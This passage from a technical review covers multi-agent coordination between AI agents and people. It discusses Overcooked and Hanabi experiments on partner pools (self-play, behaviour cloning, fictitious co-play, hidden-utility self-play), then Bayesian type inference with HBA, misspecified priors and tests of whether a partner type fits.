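The flat scores in the first four kitchens are weak evidence of a compromise because they mostly reflect the teammate. With the most capable family of teammates, both trained methods scored exactly 40 in each of these kitchens, and random actions scored between 35 and 40. With the two least capable families, both methods scored zero. The scores in the kitchen called "test wide" are more informative. The game deducts points for wrong deliveries, and the trained agents there kept losing points that an agent acting at random did not, so they could have scored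 higher by learning to do less.

### An agent that improves with experience

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) used a method closely related to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and got a different result. It trained a transformer on games that paired each of 36 partners with the best-response agent for that partner. The partners had hidden preferences, such as standing still or avoiding the dish dispenser. The transformer learned to predict what the best-response agent would do, given a record of five games and the current situation. In use, its memory starts empty and then holds the latest five games.

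Wang and colleagues tested CooT over 50 games with each of 10 or 15 unfamiliar partners in five Overcooked kitchens. Its score rose over roughly the first 15 games and then held steady. Since its memory holds only five games, the later gains probably came from better games replacing clumsy early ones. CooT averaged 68.8 points, which was 57 per cent of what the best response to each partner earned. The best other method averaged 56.3.

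Comparing CooT with a simpler agent shows where inference helps. The simpler agent learned from the same best responses but saw only the current situation, so it had to settle on one compromise. It averaged 50.8 overall. But in a kitchen where the two cooks work in separate areas, it scored 99.0 to CooT's 101.9, about 94 per cent of the best possible. So a high score alone doesn't prove that an agent infers anything about its partner. CooT's network was also larger, which may explain part of its overall lead.

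CooT adapted but the agents in ICRL4AHT did not, and several differences between the studies could explain why. CooT's test partners came from the same generator of hidden preferences as its training partners, although their actions differed considerably. CooT could also see the whole kitchen, whereas the agents in ICRL4AHT saw a five-by-five area and had to follow changing recipes. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

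When Wang and colleagues cut CooT's pool of partners from 36 to 24 and then 12, its score in the ring-shaped kitchen fell from 38.3 to 33.7 and then 29.1. Three pool sizes are too few to reveal a threshold like the one in regression.

### Clearing the memory and swapping the partner

A tester can also clear the agent's memory. If the robot that infers its partner's pot loses its memory after five soups, it goes back to fetching dishes and earns 0.6 for the next soup. The robot that always fetches dishes is unaffected. In practice, memory also holds other facts, such as what is already in a pot, so clearing it can hurt even an agent that stores nothing about its partner. A better control is to replace the memory with one from a game with a different partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a related test, in which an agent starts a new game with its memory of an earlier game with the same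 partner. If it does better than an agent starting with an empty memory, the memory contains useful information about that partner.

Wang and colleagues varied how many games CooT could remember. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored 33.9 with one game, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. They suspect that the oldest games mislead it. A Bayes-optimal agent would not, on average, do worse with more evidence, so the drop from five games to seven may be another departure from the theory, though it is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

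Swapping the partner without warning tests whether an agent can revise a conclusion. In the example, the robot that infers would go to the wrong pot once, earn nothing and then switch. When Mon-Williams and colleagues swapped partners, their agent's memory came to resemble its memory in games played with the second partner throughout. That agent had trained with swaps, whereas each of CooT's training records contained a single partner, so the test is harder for CooT. After a swap, CooT needed between one and six games to reach its usual score with the new partner, with an average of 3.7. Its memory no longer contains the old partner after five games, so the slowest recoveries may have happened only because the old evidence was gone. The quickest may have happened because similar behaviour suited both partners.

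With people, a rising score is harder to interpret, because the person is learning too. Wang and colleagues had 36 people play eight rounds with each of four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. CooT earned 63.5 points on average, the next best agent earned 53.0, and half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Participants rated CooT's ability to adapt only slightly higher than the next best agent's, at 3.1 against 2.9. Nine participants described CooT adapting to them, but another complained that it refused to adapt and kept getting in the way. Clearing the agent's memory before every round for half the participants would show how much of any improvement came from the agent.

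## What each kind of training partner assumes about people

CooT's designers gave its training partners hidden preferences. Anyone who builds a partner pool makes choices like this, and each choice is an assumption about people. By 2023, researchers working with Overcooked had four main sources of partners: copies of the agent itself, imitations of recorded people, agents saved at different stages of training, and agents with private preferences. Researchers still build on these four or use them as baselines.

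### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. One network controls both players, so every change to the agent's weights changes its partner in the same way. The partner distribution contains a single partner, which always follows the agent's own conventions.

The card game Hanabi shows how arbitrary those conventions can be. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give one another hints about colour or number. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, the first agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second agent took it to mean "play your second card".

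The same researchers asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with a self-play agent and one with an agent trained by their own method, other-play. Other-play shuffles the card colours separately for each player during training, so a convention cannot depend on a particular colour. People averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. They lost all their lives in 85 per cent of games with the first and 45 per cent with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting weights, so its score with similar agents poorly predicted its score with people.

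People can sometimes compensate for an inflexible partner. In the smallest Overcooked kitchen, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep taking one route to the serving counter even when a person stood in the way, and the players learned to keep clear. Agents trained by other methods still do better in more recent tests with people. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), participants delivered more dishes with agents trained with extra rewards for chosen behaviours than with self-play agents, and preferred them, in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a dish alone.

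Conventions explain only some of these failures. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates another cause with a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. This lights a numbered bulb, and the second player can identify the animal by whether the number is odd or even. The players need no convention, because every button gives the answer. Yet self-play agents failed with unfamiliar partners, because the second player had learned to read only the bulbs that its training partner used.

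The researchers then tested whether the same thing happens in Overcooked. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play. They trained another ten the same way, with each agent practising only with copies of itself, but started the practice from situations taken from games between different agents.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with the others | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with the others |
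|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the loss. The figures support this for Forced Coordination, where the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners fell from 61 points to 8. In the ring, the gap fell only from 118 to 71, which is consistent with the direction of travel being a real convention there.

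Self-play therefore builds in a second assumption, that a partner will create only situations that the agent's own play would produce. People often create other situations. When a player left plates on several counters, the agents in Carroll and colleagues' study would stand in a corner or keep picking up the same onion, although they could still have made soup.

### Behaviour cloning

Carroll and colleagues proposed training agents alongside a model of a person. They made one by behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a recorded person did next in each situation. The network can then play by choosing each action with the probability it predicts for that action.

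The researchers recruited people online to play Overcooked in pairs. After discarding incomplete and very low-scoring games, they had 12 to 17 games per kitchen, which they split randomly into two groups. They trained a clone on each group. One clone became the agent's training partner, and the other, the "human proxy", stood in for people during tests. Because there were few recordings, the clones took 64 hand-chosen features as input, such as the distance to the nearest onion. A clone that stayed in one place for three steps took a random action so that it wouldn't stay stuck.

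The agent then learned by trial and error with the first clone. In four of the five kitchens, it began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. Without the self-play phase, agents tended to leave all the work to the clone.

An agent trained this way has trained with one partner, a blend that hides the differences between the people in half of a small sample. In the corridor example, a single clone of all the yielders and pushers would push ahead at 26 per cent of meetings. If it had no memory, like Carroll and colleagues' clones, it would keep to that rate whatever had happened before. A robot trained with this clone would therefore gain 0.48 points on average by going, even after a run of pushes. It would collide at every meeting with a person who always pushed, whereas the robot that trained with the real mixture gave way after two.

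The choice of games also shaped the clone. Carroll and colleagues discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could earn alone (150 points in the ring), so pairs who struggled badly had no influence on what the agent learned about people. Unlike people, the clone did not learn during a game.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, checked how much of the range of human play these clones covered. For each game, they calculated the share of onions a player put in the pots and the share of soups that player delivered. The clones' games covered a narrower range than the human games.

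Carroll and colleagues first tested their agents with the human proxy. Self-play agents scored far lower with it than with themselves, and struggled to match a clone that simply imitated people. The same was true of agents from a population of three that had trained together. The agent trained with a clone scored much higher, though lower than one trained with the proxy itself. This test favours clone-trained agents, because the proxy and their training partner were made by the same method from the same group of players.

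In the harder test, sixty people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01). In some kitchens, people scored higher with it than with another person.

The advantage was smaller than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that people had worked out the self-play agents' habits. The researchers also excluded 41 games. In many of these, participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail, and an agent in public use will meet such people too. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

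The clone's accuracy seems to matter. The clone predicted people's actions much better than a self-play agent did, but it was a poor model of them in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone-trained agent had no clear lead. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a clone to a planning program, which calculated its best moves assuming that its partner would act exactly like the clone. When paired with the slightly different proxy, the program often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

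Carroll and colleagues raised another explanation for their main result, though they thought it unlikely. A clone acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so it leads the agent training with it into more situations, which might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. The later experiment with varied starting situations makes this explanation more plausible, although its test partners were all programs. Training an agent with an equally erratic partner that imitated nobody would help separate the two explanations.

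### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with a varied pool of programs. In their method, fictitious co-play, they first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from different random starting weights so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and one from the end. They then trained a new agent with memory alongside all 96 saved versions. The saved versions' weights stayed fixed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

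This pool assumes that people differ in convention and skill, and that unskilled people play like half-trained or untrained networks. The training program drew all partners equally often, so a third of the agent's partners were untrained. These partners proved very useful, even though no designer would estimate that a third of people act at random. The table shows the average number of soups delivered with three groups of test partners.

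| Test partners | All three versions | Fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Also varying the design of the partners' networks brought no further gain. With the human proxy, deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 self-play agents in the pool to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128. The extra agents came from the same procedure and may have added little new behaviour, so this plateau does not show that 32 agents cover the ways people behave.

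Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens, with agents trained by different methods. After every two games, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. Participants delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, with a clone, or in a population of 32 that learned together (p < 0.001 for each).

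The stated preferences were less decisive. People clearly preferred fictitious co-play to self-play (p < 0.001), but only narrowly preferred it to the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). In two of the kitchens, participants sometimes favoured another agent. People also preferred the clone-trained agent to the agent from the population that learned together (p = 0.003), although they delivered about as many soups with each.

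The agent's movements may explain why people did well with it. It moved in 35 per cent of time steps, more than any other agent, probably because it and its partner blocked each other less. It also used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know to move around them, while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside.

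### The dispute over human data

The results of Carroll and colleagues and of Strouse and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. Carroll and colleagues concluded that training should take account of how people really behave, and Strouse and colleagues later concluded that an agent can work well with people without any human data in its training. But in both studies, people scored higher with a clone-trained agent than with a self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues never tested a large pool of independently trained partners, and their population of three may have been too small to stay varied.

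Strouse and colleagues compared one clone with 96 programs, so their experiment changed both the source of the partners and their variety. They had only five recorded games per kitchen and used half of them to make the training clone, although they saw no noticeable difference between its performance and that of earlier clones. A fairer test of human data would use many clones of different people. Strouse and colleagues point to work in which training with several clones made agents more robust with unfamiliar programs, and suggest trying this with people.

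Their own method also used human data, although the agent did not learn from recordings of people. They used scores with unfamiliar partners, including the human proxy, to decide which agents to test with people, and they compared pool sizes by the score with that proxy.

Later results on scores mostly support Strouse and colleagues. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with varied partners in many generated kitchens and no human recordings. In a study with 73 people, the agent outscored fictitious co-play and several later pool methods in two kitchens it had never seen, but the study did not include a clone-trained agent.

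Forced Coordination is an exception. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), people scored higher there with clone-trained agents than with the matching fictitious co-play agents. The suggested reason is that no reward is possible in this kitchen with an untrained partner, so the agent learns nothing from a third of its training games. The study does not establish whether human data make an agent's play feel more fluid to people.

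Fictitious co-play also has trouble when partners need to exchange information. Gessler and colleagues built kitchens in which only one cook could see the recipe. In one kitchen, separately trained fictitious co-play agents averaged 46 points together. Self-play agents averaged 154 with copies of themselves but −55 with other, separately trained self-play agents. Fictitious co-play avoided the worst failures but produced little cooperation, possibly because the pool of training partners was small.

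An agent can score well with people in the standard kitchens without learning from recordings of them. Designers of those kitchens can generate suitable partners because they know that nearly everyone is trying to deliver as much onion soup as possible. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners if people approach the task differently. Two years later, Yu and colleagues built a kitchen where that happens.

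### The onion and tomato case

The kitchen, Distant Tomato, has two orders, a soup of three onions and a soup of three tomatoes. Each earns 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing. The tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice.

Yu and colleagues ran fictitious co-play in this kitchen, and every agent in the pool learned to cook only onion soup, which was the correct solution for the reward they trained on. The final agent therefore learned to fetch onions and fill pots with them. If a person wants tomato soup and puts a tomato in a pot, the agent adds an onion, and the soup is worthless. If the person starts again in another pot, the agent may ruin that one too.

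More self-play agents would not solve this, because each would train on the same reward and find the same answer. The half-trained versions don't help either, because they only add cooks who are bad at making onion soup. The pool still has no cook who wants tomato soup, and more evidence from the person cannot add one.

Yu and colleagues tested agents with a simple program that keeps putting tomatoes in pots and leaves the rest to its partner. The fictitious co-play agent averaged 15.6 points with it, less than the value of one soup per game. Agents from two other methods, which encouraged variety among training partners that all had the same reward, scored 20.1 and 23.3. An agent trained with the team's own method, hidden-utility self-play, scored 277.9.

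### Hidden-utility self-play

The method gives each training partner a private reward. There are two players, an agent with policy π_a and a partner with policy π_w. The agent maximises the task reward R_t, which is the ordinary score. The partner maximises a hidden reward R_w, which the agent cannot see. The two train together towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own:

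J(π_a*, π_w* | R_w) ≥ J(π_a*, π_w | R_w) for every partner policy π_w

J(π_a*, π_w* | R_t) ≥ J(π_a, π_w* | R_t) for every agent policy π_a

Here J is the expected total of the reward written after the bar, and the stars mark the equilibrium policies. Ordinary self-play is the special case in which both players have the task reward.

Yu and colleagues build each hidden reward from events in the kitchen. Each time an event occurs, the partner receives a fixed number of points for it, called a weight:

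R_w = w₁ × (event 1) + w₂ × (event 2) + ...

An event might be picking up a tomato, putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup. A partner with a weight of 10 for picking up dishes and −10 for placing onions will tend to fetch dishes and leave the pots to the other cook. The researchers drew 36 sets of weights at random and trained a partner for each. They kept the 18 partners whose behaviour differed most, judged by how often each event happened in their games. They added 18 partners that pursued the ordinary score and trained the final agent, which had memory, with the combined group of 36.

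Keeping all 36 partners with private rewards, instead of selecting among them, lowered the final agent's score with a human proxy from 160.0 to 139.2 in the ring and from 107.4 to 80.1 in Counter Circuit. This is probably because near-duplicates count as separate partners, so the agent meets their shared type more often and other types less.

The list of events and weights is a set of assumptions about people. In the three onion-only kitchens, Yu and colleagues allowed two or three values for each of six weights, which gives 216 combinations. None of them describes someone who likes to keep the left side of the kitchen clear, because none of the events refers to it.

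In Distant Tomato, the reward weights favoured partners who pick up tomatoes. The possible weights for picking one up were 0, 10 and 20, so two-thirds of the draws rewarded it and none discouraged it. During its own training, the final agent also earned a bonus for fetching a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes. The success with tomato cooks therefore shows that the method can cover a preference its designers have thought of, but it is weaker evidence about preferences they haven't thought of.

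### What the theorem covers

Yu and colleagues prove that hidden rewards can represent a very wide range of people. By their lemma, any policy that assigns probabilities to actions in each state of the game is the partner's half of a Nash equilibrium under some hidden reward.

The proof fixes the agent's policy as its best response to the partner's chosen policy. This leaves the partner with an ordinary one-player problem, and the proof works backwards from the chosen policy to a reward that makes it optimal. Roughly, the reward for an action is higher the more often that policy takes it, with a correction for what the action leads to later.

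A reward of zero everywhere would meet the definition of equilibrium given above, since every behaviour is equally good for a partner with nothing to gain. The proof rules out this trivial answer by adding a small bonus for acting unpredictably. With only this bonus, a partner would choose uniformly at random, so explaining any other behaviour requires an additional reward.

The theorem extends this from one person to a population. For any margin ε, however small, hidden rewards can be distributed so that an agent trained for the best average score with the resulting partners comes within ε of the best possible average with real people. The proof constructs this distribution by rounding each person's policy to the nearest point on a fine grid. Each grid point gets its own hidden reward, with probability equal to the share of people nearest to that point.

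This guarantees that a suitable distribution exists, but constructing it requires the true distribution of human policies, which the designers do not have. The guarantee does not cover weights drawn at random from a short list of events.

The theorem also applies only to people who do not adapt, because the policies in the proof depend only on the current state of the kitchen. Such a partner can react to an onion in its pot. Most people would switch to onion soup after the agent ruined their last two soups, to avoid losing a third, but this partner can't because it doesn't remember the earlier soups.

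### Results with people

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, over 90 per cent of whom had never played Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with four agents and ranked them by how helpful they were. They were then told to score as high as possible and played 24 games. The agents paused for seven steps before each action, because people in earlier trials had found faster agents uncomfortable and felt they could contribute little.

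In free play, volunteers preferred the hidden-utility agent in every kitchen except the ring, where they ranked an agent from a more varied form of fictitious co-play above it. When they played for points, the hidden-utility agent outscored the other agents in the two kitchens that demanded the most teamwork. In Counter Circuit, it averaged over 155 points, while no other agent reached 137. In a kitchen with three pots and three recipes, it averaged over 380, while the others averaged at most 334 and tended to ignore the middle pot.

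The results in Distant Tomato were more mixed. The table compares how the two methods performed with programs and with people. The two rows for people are for the two starting positions.

| Partner in Distant Tomato | Fictitious co-play | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Program that only places tomatoes | 15.6 | 277.9 |
| Program that places tomatoes half the time and otherwise delivers soup | 177.9 | 234.6 |
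| People playing for points, position 1 | 351.3 | 331.6 |
| People playing for points, position 2 | 320.5 | 305.9 |

The hidden-utility agent had no advantage in score when it played with people, and the small differences were well within the variation between games. But when a pot already held tomatoes, it added a wrong ingredient 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 for the fictitious co-play agent. It also added another tomato 1.41 times on average, which the fictitious co-play agent never did. Volunteers often described the hidden-utility agent as the best partner in this kitchen.

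The instruction to score high probably explains much of the difference between the programs and the people. Onion soup earns more, so a volunteer who wanted points had good reason to make it even if they would have preferred to cook something else, and every agent could help with that. The program, by contrast, kept bringing tomatoes no matter how many soups its partner spoiled.

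## What an agent does with a person its prior does not fit

The agents that spoiled tomato soup had never trained with anyone who wanted it. Other people belong to a type that is rare in the partner pool. An agent can eventually recognise such a person, so any lasting damage must come from what it does before then.

### Rare types and early moves

The cleanest evidence on rare types comes from agents that apply Bayes' rule exactly, because their behaviour does not depend on how well a network has learned to infer. One example is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), a general algorithm for type-based reasoning in which the designer supplies the list of types.

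After t moves, HBA gives type θ the probability

Pr(θ | Hₜ) = η × P(θ) × π(a₀ | H₀, θ) × π(a₁ | H₁, θ) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | Hₜ₋₁, θ)

Here P(θ) is the prior and Hₜ is the history up to move t. Each π term is the probability, under type θ, of the action the partner took, and η scales the results to add up to one. HBA then forecasts each type's probable next action, HBA's own reply, and so on for a fixed number of moves called the planning horizon. It weights these forecasts by the posterior and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The forecasts include changes in the posterior, so HBA may choose an action partly for what it would reveal about the partner.

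*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which trains agents for unfavourable mixtures of partners, calls the prior P(θ) "often neglected". Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, tested whether the choice of prior matters. They used 78 games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of the games and disagree in the other 57. HBA played each game for 100 or 10,000 rounds. Its partner was either a randomly generated type or one of two learners that kept statistics on HBA's actions. HBA's list of types always contained the partner's true type and nine others.

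The researchers compared ten ways of setting the prior. Four of them gave more weight to types that would allow a good outcome if HBA played its best against them. For example, the "utility" prior favoured types that would let HBA score highly, and the "Stackelberg" prior favoured types that would themselves score highly. Four more came from an optimisation program designed to limit the loss from mistaking one type for another. The last two were a uniform prior and a random prior that gave half the types a probability of 0.0001 each.

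HBA often identified its partner's type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. Yet the prior still affected its payoffs long afterwards, in every class of game and with every class of partner. Different priors led HBA to open with different actions, and the partner's reactions then sent the games on different courses. For example, the trigger agent, one of the generated types, keeps to a planned sequence of joint actions as long as the other player does, but after one departure it plays for safety for the rest of the game. HBA may identify this type by round five, after its own early departure from the sequence has already ended the chance to cooperate.

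Planning further ahead can weaken or strengthen the prior's effect. With a long enough horizon, HBA can detect that its opening was a mistake and steer the game back towards higher payoffs, so the prior matters less. But a longer horizon that still falls short of this can make the prior matter more. Suppose two types act alike for several moves and differ only later. An agent whose horizon ends before they differ opens the same way whatever its prior, while one that plans past that point opens to suit the type its prior makes more likely. The computation required grows exponentially with the horizon, so planning far enough ahead for the effect to fade may be impractical.

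A low prior probability did little consistent harm by itself. The random prior would have given the true type a probability of 0.0001 in about half the games, but it performed neither consistently better nor worse than the uniform prior. Some of the generated types were deterministic, so a single unexpected move could rule them out. The corridor robot learns more slowly, because each push multiplies the odds that a person is a pusher by only four. If its prior for pushers were 0.0001, it would have to see seven more pushes than hang-backs before "pusher" became the more likely type.

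It mattered more which outcomes the prior favoured. The utility prior consistently raised HBA's own payoffs. The Stackelberg prior raised the partner's payoffs, along with the sum and the product of the two players' payoffs. Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism. HBA starts by playing as if its partner will allow a particular good outcome. It often gets that outcome if the partner does allow it, and soon corrects itself if not. A designer's choice of prior therefore influences who benefits, even if the agent soon identifies everyone correctly. All the partners in these games were programs, and a person might take longer to forgive a bad opening or might forgive it immediately.

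*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) proves that HBA's predictions eventually become accurate if its partner keeps to one type on the list and HBA initially gives every type a positive probability. But accurate predictions do not always reveal the partner's type. In one example, two types both cooperate as long as HBA does. After HBA defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If HBA never defects, it predicts its partner perfectly but never learns which type it is.

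### People who match no type

The probabilities HBA assigns to the types on its list always add up to one, even if the partner matches none of them. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior in such cases ends up within a limited set of types, which depends on the model, the support of the prior and the true behaviour.

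Later work describes this set with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a person takes action a with probability p(a), and a type predicts it with probability q(a), the divergence is

K(p, q) = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a)), summed over all actions a

A type's divergence from a person is the average extra prediction loss per observation from using the type's probabilities instead of the person's true ones. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, with independent observations, the posterior concentrates near the members of the prior's support with the smallest divergence from the truth. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) traces the study of this question back to Berk. With a short list of types, the agent becomes increasingly certain of the closest one, even if it matches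 the person poorly.

Suppose the corridor robot meets a person who pushes ahead at 55 per cent of meetings. The robot's prior contains only two types: yielders, who push ahead 20 per cent of the time, and pushers, who do so 80 per cent of the time. The divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.30 for the yielder and 0.16 for the pusher, so the pusher type is closer.

Each push raises the log-odds that the person is a pusher by log 4, or about 1.39, and each time the person hangs back lowers them by the same amount. The average rise per meeting is (0.55 − 0.45) × 1.39 = 0.139, which equals the difference between the two divergences before rounding. The robot's prior of 90 per cent yielders and 10 per cent pushers sets the starting log-odds at log(1/9), or −2.2. After 50 meetings their expected value is −2.2 + 6.9 = 4.7, or 99 per cent confidence that the person is a pusher. The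 robot then predicts a push with a probability of nearly 80 per cent at each meeting, although the person still pushes at only 55 per cent of meetings.

Individual records vary widely around this average, and small differences between them have large effects.

| Pushes in 50 meetings | Probability that the person is a pusher |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.10 |
| 26 | 0.64 |
| 27 | 0.97 |
| 28 | 0.998 |

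Among people who push at 55 per cent of meetings, about half would push 28 times or more, and about a fifth would push 24 times or fewer. The robot would assign these two groups to opposite types, with more than 99 per cent confidence in each case.

The posterior may also never settle, as Berk showed with an example. In the corridor, this would happen with a person who pushes at exactly half of all meetings. Both types are then equally far from the truth, so the log-odds wander with no overall trend. Over many meetings, the robot would swing between near-certainty that the person is a yielder and near-certainty that they are a pusher.

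A person may also switch between types, perhaps yielding on quiet days and pushing when late. Earlier experiments with HBA and human players allowed for this, but HBA's usual formula does not, because it multiplies probabilities across the whole history. If one type always chooses A and another always chooses B, then once a partner has switched between them, both types have probability zero and the formula gives no answer.

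Albrecht and colleagues also study a version that adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the corridor, a robot that used this version with an even prior would settle on a 53 per cent probability of "pusher" for the person who pushes at 55 per cent of meetings. It would then expect a push at 52 per cent of meetings, which is close to the truth. But for a true pusher it would settle on only 68 per cent, and expect a push at 61 per cent of meetings instead of 80. The researchers prove that adding finds the true mixture if the types' choices become fully predictable and no longer overlap, but the corridor types meet neither condition.

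### When the person reacts

The results so far assume that the person behaves the same way whatever the agent does. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose own actions affect what they observe. The closest type then depends on the mix of actions the learner has taken. The posterior still concentrates on types close to the best available for that mix, but the mix may keep changing.

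Imagine a person who pushes at 60 per cent of meetings while the robot waits for them, and at 40 per cent while it keeps going. If the robot waits, the person looks more like a pusher, so it continues to wait, but if it keeps going, the same person looks more like a yielder, so it continues to go. A few early meetings can decide whether the robot ends up waiting or going, and later evidence then tends to confirm its early judgement of the person.

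Another person might do the opposite, pushing more often when the robot goes and hanging back more often when it waits. When the robot went, this person would look like a pusher, so the robot would start to wait. The person would then hang back more often and look like a yielder, so the robot would start to go again. It would keep switching between going and waiting even though the person followed one rule throughout.

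### When a wrong list does no harm

A robot that misjudges a person's type may still choose the right action. With the corridor's original rewards, the robot would lose an average of 0.1 points per meeting if it always went when it met the person who pushes 55 per cent of the time. Waiting is therefore better, and a robot that mistakes this person for a pusher does wait.

The outcome depends on the rewards as well as the types. Suppose a collision costs 2 points instead of 1, and another person pushes at 45 per cent of meetings. The closest type is now "yielder", so the robot expects to gain an average of 0.4 points per meeting by going, but it loses an average of 0.35. More evidence makes it more confident that it should go, so in the long run it collides with this person at nearly half of their meetings.

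Albrecht and colleagues worked out when HBA can complete a task even though its list of partner types is wrong. They compared it with an ideal agent that is always given its partner's current and future types. The main danger is what they call a critical type space, a set of situations that HBA may enter and never leave, although it could still finish the task from there and predicts that it will.

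In their example, the task is to choose the same action as a partner who alternates between L and R, starting with L. HBA has two types on its list: one always chooses R, and the other repeats L, R, R. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict R in the second round, so HBA succeeds by that round. If the list contained only a type that alternates starting with R, HBA would choose the opposite of its partner's action in every round.

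The researchers proved four guarantees of increasing strength.

| What HBA achieves | Condition that is enough to ensure it |
|---|---|
| Some chance of finishing, if the ideal agent has one | No trap, and HBA takes only actions that really can lead to success |
| Certain success, if the ideal agent is certain to succeed | No trap, and HBA moves only into situations that the ideal agent might also enter |
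| The same chance of finishing, if neither agent prefers to finish sooner | No trap, and HBA takes only actions that the ideal agent might also take |
| The same chance of finishing within any given time | The two agents' games match step by step in probability |

The last condition is a probabilistic bisimulation. It lets the two agents take different routes, as long as corresponding situations lead to corresponding situations with equal probability. Existing software methods can check for it. But all four conditions refer to the partner's true behaviour, which designers can look up for a program but not for a person. The guarantees also cover only whether the task gets finished, which may happen even with a very poor partner if the person does all the adapting.

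One practical safeguard is to add to the list a general learning model that predicts the partner's behaviour from their actions. If the model is certain to learn how the partner behaves, any trap eventually disappears. But people may lose patience before then, and the safeguard works only if they behave in ways the model can learn.

### Testing whether any type fits

A posterior of 99 per cent means that one type explains the evidence much better than the others on the list, but that type may still explain it badly. In the corridor, a true pusher would push 28 times or fewer in only about one in 10,000 runs of 50 meetings. A person with such a record is therefore very unlikely to be a pusher, although the robot assigns a probability of 99.8 per cent to that type.

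Albrecht and colleagues designed a test that an agent can run during an interaction to check whether a hypothesized type fits its partner. At each step, the agent uses the type to generate an imaginary action for the partner. It then scores the real and imaginary actions by how well they agree with the type's predictions. One scoring rule divides the action's probability under that type by the probability of the type's most likely action. Another compares how often each action occurred with how often the type predicted it.

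The agent also generates many more imaginary records to learn how much the scores vary by chance. It uses these to calculate a p-value, which measures how unusual the real record would be if the type were correct. In the experiments, the agent rejected the type if the p-value was below 0.01.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, with partners whose action probabilities changed at random and did not depend on the agent. The type being tested was correct in half of the interactions. With a suitable choice of scoring rules, the test was right at nearly every step, even when the partner had 20 possible actions. A full update took less than 10 milliseconds on average. Comparing action frequencies alone worked poorly because the different behaviours had similar frequencies in the long run.

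The test was less reliable with partners who reacted to the agent. It still usually accepted correct types, but its results with wrong types were mixed. Two types may differ only in how they respond to something the agent never does, and then the agent can't tell them apart however long it watches. When the agents acted at random, they saw more of their partners' behaviour, and the test rejected many more wrong types. It still missed many when the partners were small neural networks, some of which behaved almost identically.

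A care robot could use this kind of probing to find out how someone reacts to a clumsy movement, but the person may not want to be experimented on. An agent that rejects every type on its list also needs another way to choose its actions. Albrecht and colleagues suggest using a new set of types or a cautious default, such as the action with the best guaranteed payoff.

### Where a trained network may differ

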